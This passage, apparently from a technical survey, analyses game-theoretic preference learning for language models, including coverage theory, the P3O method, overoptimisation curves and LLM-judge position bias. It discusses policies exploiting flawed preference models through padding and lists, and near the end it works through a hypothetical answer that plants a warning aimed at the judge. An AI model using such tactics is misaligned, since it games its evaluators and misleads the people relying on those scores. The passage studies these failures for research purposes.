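under people's true preferences. This can be very weak. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed win rate is 1/2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.10, and at C = 6.25 it reaches zero. The bound is looser than it has to be. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the square of their difference is no larger than the difference itself, and using this directly in the proof removes the factor of 2. The guarantee in the example becomes 0.30, which is better but still allows a covered rival to win 70% of the time. The proof also leaves out the KL terms, so strictly it applies to the game without a penalty.

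The guarantee does not depend on how well the data cover the remaining answers, but it also does not apply to rivals that give them. If y3 is the best answer, a policy that always gives y1 loses to one that always gives y3, and results from the restricted game will never show that loss.

Gupta and colleagues studied this trade-off in small games with three answers, where they could search all the policies on a grid. They sampled 500 pairs and varied how often the data policy wrote y3, from never to one answer in five. When the true equilibrium gave y3 only 10% of the time, mildly restricting the opponent worked consistently well, particularly when y3 was very rare in the data. When the true equilibrium gave y3 more weight, the ordinary equilibrium without pessimism could do well, because even a few comparisons might show that y3 was good. They recommend the restricted version as a safe default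 because developers don't normally know which case applies.

### Is it enough to cover one good policy?

When answers have scores, data that cover one good policy can be enough to learn a policy about as good. The learner can estimate the good policy's average reward accurately and discount its estimates for other policies. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, for a variant of DPO that penalises large departures from the reference policy more heavily.

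A policy in a game is only as good as its record against its rivals, and the data may not include the rivals. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, construct two games in which each player has two moves. The dataset shows the payoff for three of the four combinations. The fourth payoff is 0 in one game and 1 in the other, and this is enough to change both players' equilibrium moves. Since the games look identical in the data, no algorithm can be sure of getting the duality gap below 0.25 in both, however many samples it has. (The gap here is the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies.)

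Cui and Du prove that *unilateral coverage* is sufficient and that no weaker condition on the dataset works for all games. Unilateral coverage means that, for each player, the data cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. The data needn't cover two bad policies playing each other. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies the condition to learning from human feedback with several agents.

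For a language model, unilateral coverage means that the preference data contains informative comparisons between the equilibrium policy's answers and every answer a rival policy might give. In the example with y3, no policy meets this condition because the data contains no comparisons involving y3.

Preference games are a special case, because they are antisymmetric, and Cui and Du's two games are not. Antisymmetry might have made the problem easier. Huang and colleagues show that it doesn't, with four answers called a, b, c and d. The dataset contains only comparisons among a, b and c, and all of them are ties. The true preferences are one of two possibilities, which differ in how the three answers fare against d:

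| | a against d | b against d | c against d |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | ties | always loses | always wins |
| World 2 | always loses | ties | always loses |

In world 1 nothing beats a, and in world 2 nothing beats b, so in either world the data cover an unbeaten policy. But the data don't show which world is real. The best hedge is to choose b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, yet in either world some rival wins 62.5% of comparisons against it. The theorem states a looser bound that holds for any number of comparisons. As with y3, the best hedge gives some weight to the answer that nobody compared.

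Huang and colleagues also show that a weaker condition than unilateral coverage can be enough. Their method, adapted to self-play, gets close to an equilibrium if, for any policy, the data cover some nearly best reply to it. If the strongest reply is always a familiar kind of answer, missing data about strange answers do no harm. This fits with the guarantee of Gupta and colleagues, which applies only to covered rivals. If covered rivals are always about as strong as the best uncovered ones, beating the covered ones is nearly enough. But the dataset can't confirm that they are. In the example with four answers, the data don't show whether d is a strong reply to c.

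Ye and colleagues prove that, in the pessimistic game with a KL penalty, the learned policy's shortfall from equilibrium shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. The shortfall also grows with the square root of a coverage coefficient, which measures how much larger the preference model's squared error can be on comparisons between the equilibrium policy and its worst-covered rival than on comparisons from the dataset.

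They then conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes" for a language model. They cite an earlier RLHF run in which the trained policy's answers were on average more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the starting model. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's Gemma models (7 billion and 2 billion parameters) on 15,000 prompts. If √C were e^25 in the bound of Gupta and colleagues, the bound would give no guarantee unless ε were below about 10^−23.

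These ratios somewhat overstate the problem because they concern the probability of exact texts, and a preference model can judge a text correctly without having seen it. Gupta and colleagues show that if preferences depend linearly on a set of shared features, the data only have to cover the directions in which those features vary. But neither paper shows that the preference models people train generalise this well, and where they don't, optimisation will lead a policy to the answers they misjudge.

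### What the KL penalty changes

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They find that covering a single policy is enough for general preferences when the game includes a KL penalty. The learner can also use the best-fitting preference model as it is, without pessimism. The error falls faster too, in proportion to one over the number of comparisons.

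This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which concern games without a penalty. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the equilibrium policy and the opponent's best replies all give each answer a probability within a factor of e^(1/τ) of the reference policy's. Any two of these policies are therefore within a factor of e^(2/τ) of each other, so data that cover one cover all of them to some degree.

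The penalty makes coverage easy to satisfy only when τ is large enough to also stop the policy from changing much. At τ = 1, the factor between two policies is about 7, but training can't make any answer even three times as likely as before. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, the factor is e^250, or more than 10^108.

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) obtains the same fast rate for the penalised game, also without pessimism, but it assumes unilateral coverage and describes it as necessary, citing Cui and Du. Cui and Du's lower bound is for games without a penalty, so it doesn't rule out the weaker requirement. Both results suggest that pessimism is unnecessary when coverage is good.

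An alternative to proving theorems about missing data is to collect more data. Ye and colleagues propose querying the oracle during training. One policy plays the equilibrium of the current preference model, while a second searches for answers whose comparison with the first policy's answers is most uncertain. The oracle then labels the resulting pairs. Formenti and colleagues train policies to find pairs where the preference model reverses a clear human preference, so that people can label them. Because these errors aren't known in advance, they use disagreement among an ensemble of preference models to guide the search. In small experiments on held-out prompts, the trained policies produced more disagreement and found more such errors.

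### P3O, step by step

Solving the restricted pessimistic game exactly would mean searching over all covered opponents and all plausible preference models. Gupta and colleagues replace this search with a training loop called Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O). The loop updates a policy π, an opponent π̄ that is a moving average of past policies, and a preference model P. The policy and the opponent start as copies of the reference policy μ, and the preference model starts as P₀, the ordinary fit to the human comparisons.

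Leaving aside an optional change to the opponent, the policy tries to raise the following quantity and the preference model tries to lower it:

P(π beats π̄) − τ KL(π, μ) + λ D(P₀, P)

D is the average KL divergence between the original model's probabilities and the current model's, measured on pairs of answers like those in the dataset, and λ sets its weight. (The paper prints the last term with a minus sign, which would push the preference model away from the data. The text makes clear that the term is there to keep it close.) Each step of training goes as follows:

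1. The policy and the opponent answer a batch of prompts, and the current preference model compares the answers.
2. The policy takes a gradient step toward answers that win, minus the usual penalty for drifting from μ.
3. The preference model takes a gradient step in the other direction, lowering the policy's win rate as far as the λ term allows.
4. The opponent moves a small way toward the new policy.

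Without the third step this would be close to Nash-EMA, the method from Munos and colleagues that also uses a moving-average opponent.

The third step makes the pessimism selective. Suppose the policy has begun to write lists, the opponent still writes plain paragraphs, and the original model gives lists a 60% chance of winning. Suppose also that λ is 10 and, for simplicity, that the preference model can adjust this probability without affecting any others. If half of the comparisons in the dataset are between a list and a paragraph, lowering the probability far would make the model fit the data much worse, so it settles at about 55%. Lists still win, and the policy keeps writing them. If only one comparison in a hundred is between a list and a paragraph, the probability settles at about 6%, and the policy goes back to paragraphs. A KL penalty on the policy would treat both cases the same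 if lists were equally rare under the reference policy, because it doesn't depend on how much evidence there is for the preference. In a real network the probabilities share parameters, so the adjustment is much less precise.

The same calculation shows that P3O can't correct for misleading comparisons, because its pessimism only addresses missing ones. If the dataset has plenty of comparisons but the labellers favoured lists for bad reasons, the λ term protects that preference just as it would a sound one.

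The loop also loses some of the theory's guarantees. The covered set is too hard to compute, so P3O can instead pull the opponent toward the data policy by mixing π̄ with that policy in a proportion α. Gupta and colleagues then simplify the objective using an upper bound, though they acknowledge that maximising the bound isn't equivalent to maximising the original. In their language-model experiments, they set α to zero because they considered the reference and data policies similar. Those experiments therefore test the adversarial preference model without explicitly restricting the opponent, and the guarantee of 1/2 − 2√(Cε) doesn't apply to them.

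A second algorithm, Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO), runs the same loop, with the same moving opponent and adversarial training of the oracle, but replaces the preference model with a scalar reward model. It converts scores into win probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. On summarisation, both algorithms beat the methods without pessimism, and P3O beat PRPO.

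## Does quality fall with longer training, as it does with scalar rewards?

Quality can also fall with longer training on pairwise preferences. In the clearest experiment, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained policies on a learned preference model, using a method that amounts to self-play, and measured their win rates with a larger model. On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern for scalar rewards. Nobody seems to have established whether game-theoretic training delays the fall or makes it milder.

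The other experiments are harder to interpret. Some evaluate only the final policies, so they can't show a decline during training. Others use an evaluator that favours the same kinds of answers as the oracle, so scores can rise while quality falls.

### The same policies under two judges

The earliest evidence comes from Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiments on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. The policies had 770 million parameters and trained for 10,000 steps, and the preference model had 3 billion parameters. Munos and colleagues compared every pair of finished policies twice, judging once with that preference model and once with PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model.

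All win rates in the table are against the policy trained on a scalar reward. As before, β is the weight of the reference policy in the Nash-MD opponent.

| Policy | Win rate under the training preference | Win rate under PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.741 | 0.489 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 0.769 | 0.598 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.375 | 0.744 | 0.561 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.5 | 0.661 | 0.501 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.75 | 0.340 | 0.284 |
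| Nash-EMA | 0.640 | 0.468 |
| Fixed reference as opponent | 0.167 | 0.148 |

Munos and colleagues trained twelve policies on the preference model, including five that the table leaves out. All twelve did worse under PaLM 2 than under the preference model, by an average of 15 percentage points. Nine beat the reward-trained policy under the preference model, but only two did so by more than the sampling error under PaLM 2.

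Policies that had learned to exploit the preference model would produce this pattern. But the comparison favours them in the first column, because the reward-trained policy was trained against a different network, and any tricks it learned there would work less well on this judge. Munos and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with the reward model as the judge, so their results don't show which kind of training led to more exploitation.

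A noisier judge would also lower a winning policy's score, because noise pulls every win rate toward 50%. But noise would have raised the scores of the policies that were already losing, and those lost by slightly more under PaLM 2.

The KL penalty is another possible explanation. Munos and colleagues describe the first set of figures as regularised preferences, meaning that each win rate includes the penalty terms from the game. If the reward-trained policy had drifted further from the reference than the self-play policy, the difference in penalties would raise self-play's regularised win rate. But self-play scores 0.981 against the starting model, which has no penalty, and a plain win rate can't exceed 1, so self-play's penalty is at most 0.019. The reward-trained policy scores 0.975 against the same opponent, so its penalty is at most 0.025. The penalties can therefore explain only about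 a tenth of self-play's drop from 0.741 to 0.489, subject to some sampling error.

Zeng and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still cite the 0.598 result as experimental evidence for Nash learning. The policy's win is real, and because it also scored highest under the training preference model, Munos and colleagues didn't need PaLM 2 to identify it. But its margin above 50% fell from 27 points under the training preference model to 10 under PaLM 2.

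### Was the weakest policy hacking?

The policy trained against the fixed reference loses to self-play 92% of the time under the training preference model and 79% under PaLM 2, the outside judge. Munos and colleagues suggest that this policy may show "preference hacking", having adapted too closely to the preference model and to that one opponent. However, a policy that had exploited the preference model should score well under it and badly under PaLM 2, whereas this one scores badly under both and does a little better under PaLM 2.

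Training maximised this policy's regularised win rate against the starting model, and the policy reached 0.933. Every other trained policy scored higher, although none had that target. If this policy had overfitted to its opponent, it should have scored highest.

A more likely explanation is that training stalled because a fixed opponent soon provides little training signal. For example, if Bradley-Terry holds and the reference's answers score 0, two candidate answers that score 3.5 and 4.6 would beat them 97% and 99% of the time, a difference of only 2 percentage points. Against an opponent whose answers score 4, they would win 38% and 65% of the time, a difference of 27 points. Munos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits both sets of results.

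### Five methods over thousands of steps

To track quality during training, Gupta and colleagues saved a copy of each policy every 500 steps and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, to compare each copy's answers with the starting model's. They ran each comparison twice, once in each order, to cancel out position bias.

They ran two tasks:

- For TL;DR summaries, the policy had 770 million parameters, and the preference and reward models had 3 billion each. Training lasted 20,000 steps.
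- For helpfulness, the policy had to write an assistant's next reply in dialogues from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected. The policy, the preference model and the reward model had 8 billion parameters each, and the learning curves cover 10,000 steps.

The comparison includes the two pessimistic methods from the previous section, P3O and PRPO, and three methods without pessimism: DPO, Nash-EMA and REINFORCE. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here to maximise a scalar reward.

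Measured by the training signal, all five methods (DPO, REINFORCE, Nash-EMA, P3O and PRPO) kept improving, and REINFORCE finished ahead of the two pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO. Gemini ranked them differently. On summaries, DPO improved and then got substantially worse, while REINFORCE and Nash-EMA levelled off below P3O and PRPO, which held their quality to the end. On helpfulness, Nash-EMA reached about the same win rate over the starting model as the pessimistic methods.

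The Nash-EMA curves suggest that a game-trained policy stops improving without getting worse when the evaluator has been used to choose a safe KL penalty. Gupta and colleagues tried penalties from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the strength that gave each of the three ordinary methods its best result with Gemini. Without this tuning, the outcome can be much worse. When REINFORCE trained on summaries with a penalty of 0.01 or less, its win rate stayed close to 1 according to the reward model but kept falling according to Gemini.

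P3O and PRPO ran with a penalty of 0.00001, which is 10,000 times weaker than the best setting for REINFORCE on summaries. At that strength the penalty does almost nothing, so their stability must come from elsewhere, most likely from the adversarial training of the preference or reward model. (SPPO, which has no penalty toward the original model, also declines from its third round, as a later section explains.)

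### Longer answers and more lists

Gupta and colleagues could measure changes in the length and format of the answers without any judge. On helpfulness, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA ended up with replies about 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. Nearly all of REINFORCE's replies and more than half of Nash-EMA's became lists. P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the share of lists in the preference data, though their replies also grew longer than those in the data. On summarization, all three ordinary methods wrote longer summaries, while P3O and PRPO settled at the average length of the summaries people had preferred.

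The game may be why Nash-EMA produced a smaller share of lists than REINFORCE. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two methods differ in the oracle, the opponent and the penalty. Replies were also limited to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so they had little room to grow longer.

A policy can change in these ways without moving far in KL divergence. Gupta and colleagues report that REINFORCE inflated the length of its summaries while staying closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did. (The caption to their plot gives the opposite order, but the text is more plausible for summaries, given how much stronger REINFORCE's penalty was.) For example, a policy that produced only the longest tenth of the reference's answers, in the same relative proportions, would give much longer answers on average, but its KL divergence from the reference would be only log 10, or about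 2.3.

KL divergence is a poor measure of exploitation on its own. It measures how unusual the answers are under the reference policy, and long answers aren't very unusual. Policies trained with P3O and PRPO could move further from the reference policy and still write short summaries, because they changed features other than length.

### When the evaluator favours the same answers

In head-to-head comparisons, P3O and PRPO beat every ordinary method on both tasks except Nash-EMA on helpfulness. Gupta and colleagues attribute the exception to the judge, Gemini, which favoured the same long, list-heavy replies as the training preference model. They had first told Gemini to pick the more helpful reply. When they instead told it to pick a helpful reply that was "not overly verbose", the win rates of P3O and PRPO against Nash-EMA rose sharply, with all the policies unchanged.

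An evaluator like this can show improvement when quality is falling. Suppose that people prefer a plain answer to a padded one 70% of the time, but the oracle gives the padded answer a 60% chance of winning and the evaluator gives it 55%. As the policy moves from plain answers to padded ones, its win rate over the starting model rises from 50% to 55% under the evaluator but falls from 50% to 30% under human judgment. A second judge is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first, and here the evaluator also favors padding, even though it is separate from the oracle and more accurate.

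The same problem affects the summarisation results, this time in favour of the pessimistic methods. Gupta and colleagues told Gemini that it was a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", which put DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA at a disadvantage because they wrote longer summaries than P3O and PRPO. This wording may explain some of the measured gap, and perhaps some of DPO's decline.

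One of the sample outputs shows why this matters. A Reddit user who had a baby a year ago writes that running now hurts, and asks for exercises or advice on whether to see a physio. Nash-EMA's summary takes 61 words and mentions the baby and the physio. P3O's takes 22 words and mentions neither. A rater who likes very short summaries would choose P3O's, but someone about to give medical advice might well want the longer one. (Gupta and colleagues picked the examples by hand, so they illustrate the difference without showing how common it is.)

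Nash-EMA's answers drifted well beyond the preference data in length and use of lists. That drift can be counted regardless of the evaluator's prompt, but the measured loss in quality depends on how the prompt is worded. Neither wording shows how users would have judged the answers, so these results don't establish that the extra length was harmless.

Munos and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem because they gave PaLM 2 the same "expert summary rater" prompt that their preference model had started from. Training on human comparisons then changed the preference model, so the two judges weren't identical. But if the prompt favored some kind of summary, both judges could have shared that bias, and the real drop in quality would be larger than they measured.

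### Image models and an evaluator that is the oracle

In a more recent experiment with image generators, the evaluator and the oracle are the same. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapted Nash training to two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. For each prompt, the current model generates eight images, and five automatic scorers rank them. One scorer, CLIP, measures how well the image matches the text, and another rates how attractive the image is. The images with the best and worst average ranks become the winner and loser of a training pair.

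Hu and colleagues evaluate the trained models with those five scorers. Their method has the highest average win rate on all three test sets and for both image models. With SDXL on the Parti-Prompts test set, it beats the original model in 77% of comparisons, against 72% for an online version of DPO. This is good evidence that the method optimises the five scorers, but little evidence that people would like the pictures more, because exploiting a flaw in a scorer would also raise the win rate.

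Even so, the separate scores suggest a trade-off. On Parti-Prompts, the trained SDXL model beats the original 85% of the time on attractiveness but only 46% of the time on CLIP. Its average CLIP score still rises slightly, so its gains must be fewer but larger on average than its losses. Averaging the ranks lets a picture win a training pair despite matching its prompt less well, as long as it does better on the other measures.

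Hu and colleagues also vary how strongly each update holds the model to its original version rather than to its previous one. Pure self-play, which has no pull toward the original, scored lower than weighting the two versions equally. They suggest that the original model acts as an anchor that reduces reward hacking. The experiment doesn't test this, because a model that had hacked the five scorers would get high scores from them. The lower scores suggest that pure self-play was less stable or less effective at optimising them.

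### A self-play curve with a gold judge

Tang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by copying Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, but with pairwise preference models instead of scalar reward models. Their gold judge has 11 billion parameters, and the proxy that the policy trains on has 770 million.

The gold judge compares the policy with a fixed baseline trained directly on the gold judge's preferences, which serve as the ground truth. A policy that wins half the time therefore matches the baseline. The researchers measure this win rate and the KL divergence from the starting model at many points in training. They repeat the measurements on summarisation, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers.

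The training method is online IPO (identity preference optimisation). The current policy writes two answers, the proxy picks a winner, and the policy changes to reduce

[log(π(winner) / μ(winner)) − log(π(loser) / μ(loser)) − 1/(2τ)]²

where μ and τ have the same meaning as before. The loss pushes the policy to favour the winner over the loser by a fixed margin, measured relative to the reference.

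This doesn't look like a game, but *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that on average it gives the same update as self-play. The argument is short. Let h be the log ratio of the first answer minus that of the second, and let P be the oracle's probability that the first answer wins. The expected loss for the pair is

P × (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − P) × (h + 1/(2τ))²

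and reducing it moves h in proportion to

P − 1/2 − τh

That is the oracle's margin minus a penalty for drift, as in the self-play update of Munos and colleagues. The second answer's log ratio in h has no effect on average because the policy draws the two answers independently. If the proxy always picks the likelier winner, the result still holds, but for an oracle that rounds its probabilities to 0 or 1. So the online curves of Tang and colleagues effectively show self-play against a learned preference model.

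On all four datasets, the gold win rate rises with KL divergence and then falls. Tang and colleagues measured the proxy's accuracy against the gold judge on pairs that the policy produced at each stage of training, and found that it declined as the policy moved away from the original data. This helps explain the fall in win rate and is direct evidence for the coverage problem in the previous section.

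Tang and colleagues still found overoptimisation when they kept the same proxy and increased the policy to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters. The larger policies reached a higher peak, at a similar KL divergence. Tang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the proxy is the bottleneck, as Gao and colleagues had for scalar rewards. They caution that KL values aren't strictly comparable across policy sizes, because each size has its own starting model.

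The gold judge avoids the circularity only because the experiment defines its judgments as correct. It was trained on the original human comparisons, and the proxy was trained on the gold judge's labels. If people's choices in the original data favoured long answers for bad reasons, both models could pick up the same preference, and the experiment would count it as correct. The measured fall in quality comes only from differences between the two models, so it leaves out any error they share. A later section covers similar experiments with LLM judges.

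### What sampling from the current policy changes

Tang and colleagues compared online training, which uses the policy's current answers, with offline training, which applies the same loss to a fixed dataset. Both overoptimise, but the online version peaks higher on every dataset and generally has a better gold win rate at the same KL divergence.

To test whether online training does better only because it sees a wider range of answers, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. This helped little on three of the four datasets, though it closed much of the gap on the Chatbot Arena data. The offline policy had the same answers and verdicts, so the difference was that it did not see them at the point in training when it was likely to produce them.

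*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that offline methods do worse because they restrain the policy only on the answers in a fixed dataset. The term τh in the formula above acts as a KL penalty when the answers come from the current policy. When they come from a fixed dataset, the policy can drift toward answers outside it without being penalized.

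This favours both self-play and ordinary reinforcement learning on a scalar reward, since both always train on current answers. Tang and colleagues didn't test a scalar reward model, so we can't tell from their curves whether the pairwise oracle or the game helped. A fair test would give both kinds of oracle the same data, train both policies online, and compare their peak quality under the gold judge.

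### Has anyone fitted a scaling law?

Quality apparently doesn't fall with longer training in a preference game. Tang and colleagues plot the curves for a pairwise preference model and present this as a new contribution, but unlike Gao and colleagues, they don't fit a formula to the curves.

The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which covers the offline methods DPO, IPO and SLiC. The experiments used TL;DR summaries, seven penalty strengths and policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, performance usually rose and then fell. With weak penalties, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

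The formula that Gao and colleagues use for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form they use for best-of-n sampling, fits about as well, so the data don't establish which of these two formulas is right. Neither can hold as the KL divergence keeps growing, because both eventually predict win rates below zero.

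The exact form of the loss may matter less than these differences suggest. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compares several offline losses on data labelled by a large preference model. Each loss needed a different penalty strength to perform best, but all peaked at the same KL divergence. If that carried over to games, the point where quality starts to fall would depend mainly on the oracle and its data. This is only a guess, because offline training has no opponent that changes during training.

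To fit a law for a game, researchers would need to repeat the experiment of Tang and colleagues with preference models of different sizes and different numbers of comparisons. They would also have to decide how to measure quality, because a win rate depends on the opponent, whereas a scalar gold score puts every policy on one scale. In the three-person example from the first section, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each two times in three. If the baseline always gives y2, a policy that switches from y2 to y1 improves its win rate from 50% to 67%. But the strongest opponent still beats the policy two times in three, by giving y1 before the switch and y3 afterwards.

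## Can a policy exploit the order in which answers are shown?

A policy can gain little from a judge's preference for the first or second answer, because the policy doesn't choose where its own answers appear. The preference mostly hides real differences in quality, which makes training slower and noisier. A policy could exploit the order only by writing text that helps more in one position than in the other, and nobody seems to have documented a policy that learned to do this. The usual fixes for this preference can still distort training, especially discarding verdicts that change with the order.

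An LLM judge reads both answers in one prompt, so one of them has to come first. Write F(y, y′) for the probability that the judge picks y when y comes first and y′ second. If the order makes no difference, then

F(y, y′) + F(y′, y) = 1

This is the antisymmetry that Munos and colleagues assume. Position bias is a systematic failure of it. A sum above 1 means that the judge favours the first slot, and a sum below 1 means that it favours the second. A simple model adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first:

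F(y, y′) = σ(g + b)

Here g is the gap in quality between y and y′ as the judge sees it, and a negative b favours the second slot.

### How large is the bias?

The size of the bias varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert human judgments, and showed each pair in both orders. The first slot's share of wins differed from one half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. In the simple model, GPT-5.4's figure corresponds to a bonus of at least about 0.3 in size, and Qwen's to at least 0.8. These are minimums because the order matters less when one answer is clearly better. The researchers had switched off the judges' built-in reasoning, which might have changed the results.

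A judge that favors neither position overall can still change its verdicts in both directions when the answers are swapped. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) swapped the answers in 2,205 pairs across seven languages and asked twelve judges to compare them on five criteria, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times |
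|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

Newer judges' verdicts can also depend on the order in which answers are shown. In *mimeo* (2026), grok-4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders on 60% to 93% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question.

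Some of these changes could be indecision. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p, independently each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Across 9,312 judgments by four families of open-weight models, 55.4% of pairs changed winner after the swap, and for Gemma the figure was 78.8%. Both rates are above one half, so indecision alone can't explain them. A judge that ignored the content would need to pick the first slot about 88% of the time to match Gemma's rate, which corresponds to b = 2.

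A judge's b changes from one dataset to another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, swapping the answers changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured a rate of 78.7% on one dataset of long-form writing. The direction also varies. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot in the table above, but on news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026) it picked the second slot in both orders for 273 comparisons and the first slot in both orders for 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a tilt of only 4 points on MT-Bench, but on those summaries it picked the second slot in both orders for 794 comparisons and the first slot in both orders for one, with a fitted slot effect of −2.35. A bonus of 1 is therefore unremarkable, and a bonus of 3 is extreme but not absurd.

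The effect of answer order also depends on the quality gap between the answers. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 100,000 verdicts from 15 older judges and found that swapping the answers changed the verdict less often when one answer was clearly better. Part of this relationship comes from their definition of the gap, which uses the judge's own win rates and counts a changed verdict as a tie, so a judge whose verdicts change often will appear to face small gaps. But the simple model predicts the same pattern, since a position bonus matters most when the answers are otherwise close. This is a problem for self-play, where the two answers are often about equally good.

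### What does it do to the game?

If y has a gap of 0.4 in its favour and the answer in the first slot gets a bonus of 1, then F(y, y′) is 0.80 and F(y′, y) is 0.65. These sum to 1.45, when they would sum to 1 if order had no effect. When the two answers are identical, the one in the first slot wins 73% of the time instead of half.

The effect on the game depends on how the training loop assigns payoffs. If each player's payoff comes from a query that puts its own answer first, the two payoffs add up to more than 1 and the game is no longer constant-sum. If a single query settles both payoffs, they add up to 1, but the player in the first slot has an advantage. The other player can't guarantee half the wins, and the players' equilibrium policies may differ. Several theorems in the second section then don't apply, because they assume antisymmetry or require identical answers to score exactly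 one half.

Averaging over both orders repairs this:

P(y beats y′) = ½ × [F(y, y′) + 1 − F(y′, y)]

Swapping y and y′ turns P into 1 − P, so an answer scores one half against itself. A bonus that depends only on an answer's position also can't change which answer has the higher average, so a Condorcet winner is still the equilibrium.

If the preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium can still change, because the bonus shrinks large and small margins by different proportions. In case 3 of the second section, the equilibrium policy pads half its answers. Adding a slot bonus of 3 to the oracle and averaging over both orders raises that share to 56%.

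Position bias can also produce preference cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more non-transitive verdicts where position bias was stronger. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced these verdicts by 17% to 44% for stronger judges. But it could increase them for weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averages were near 0.5, where a tiny error can create or remove a cycle.

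### A bonus that no answer can claim

Here is what happens to a real gap of 0.4 when the judge sees the better answer in each slot half the time.

| Slot bonus b | Better answer wins in first slot | Better answer wins in second slot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.354 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 0.069 | 0.518 |

A bonus of 1 reduces the better answer's lead by about a fifth. A bonus of 3 reduces it by more than four fifths, although the better answer stays ahead. With a bonus of 3, the training signal is so much smaller that a KL penalty of the same strength restrains the policy about five times as much. The bonus removes information from the signal without benefiting the policy.

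Suppose instead that the training loop always puts the policy's answer first. With b = 1, the policy wins 73% of comparisons against an exact copy of itself, which its developers might mistake for improvement. But every answer the policy could give gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't favor one answer over another. In the update rule of Munos and colleagues, adding a constant to the win rate has no effect on average, because a policy can't make all its answers more likely at once. Always going first does weaken the training signal, much as before. With b = 3, improving an answer by 0.4 raises its win rate only from 95.3% to 96.8%.

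A fixed order can also make a poor judge look good. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter judge, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following test with the answers in one order and 29.6 with the order reversed. The average is about 53, hardly better than guessing. That project randomises the order when collecting rewards for policy training.

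### Text that works in only one slot

A policy can gain from the order only if the effect of what it writes depends on whether the judge reads its answer first or second. For example, an answer might warn the judge about mistakes in other answers, and the warning would have more effect if the judge read it before the other answer.

Suppose that such a warning is worth 2 points in the first slot and nothing in the second, and that b = 1. If the policy always goes first, adding the warning raises its win rate against an equally good answer from 73% to 95%. If both orders are averaged, the answer with the warning still wins 61% of the time. Order averaging therefore makes the game fair between the players but still rewards the warning. Self-play doesn't remove the warning either, just as it didn't remove padding in the second section, because an answer without the warning would win only 39%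 of the time against one with it.

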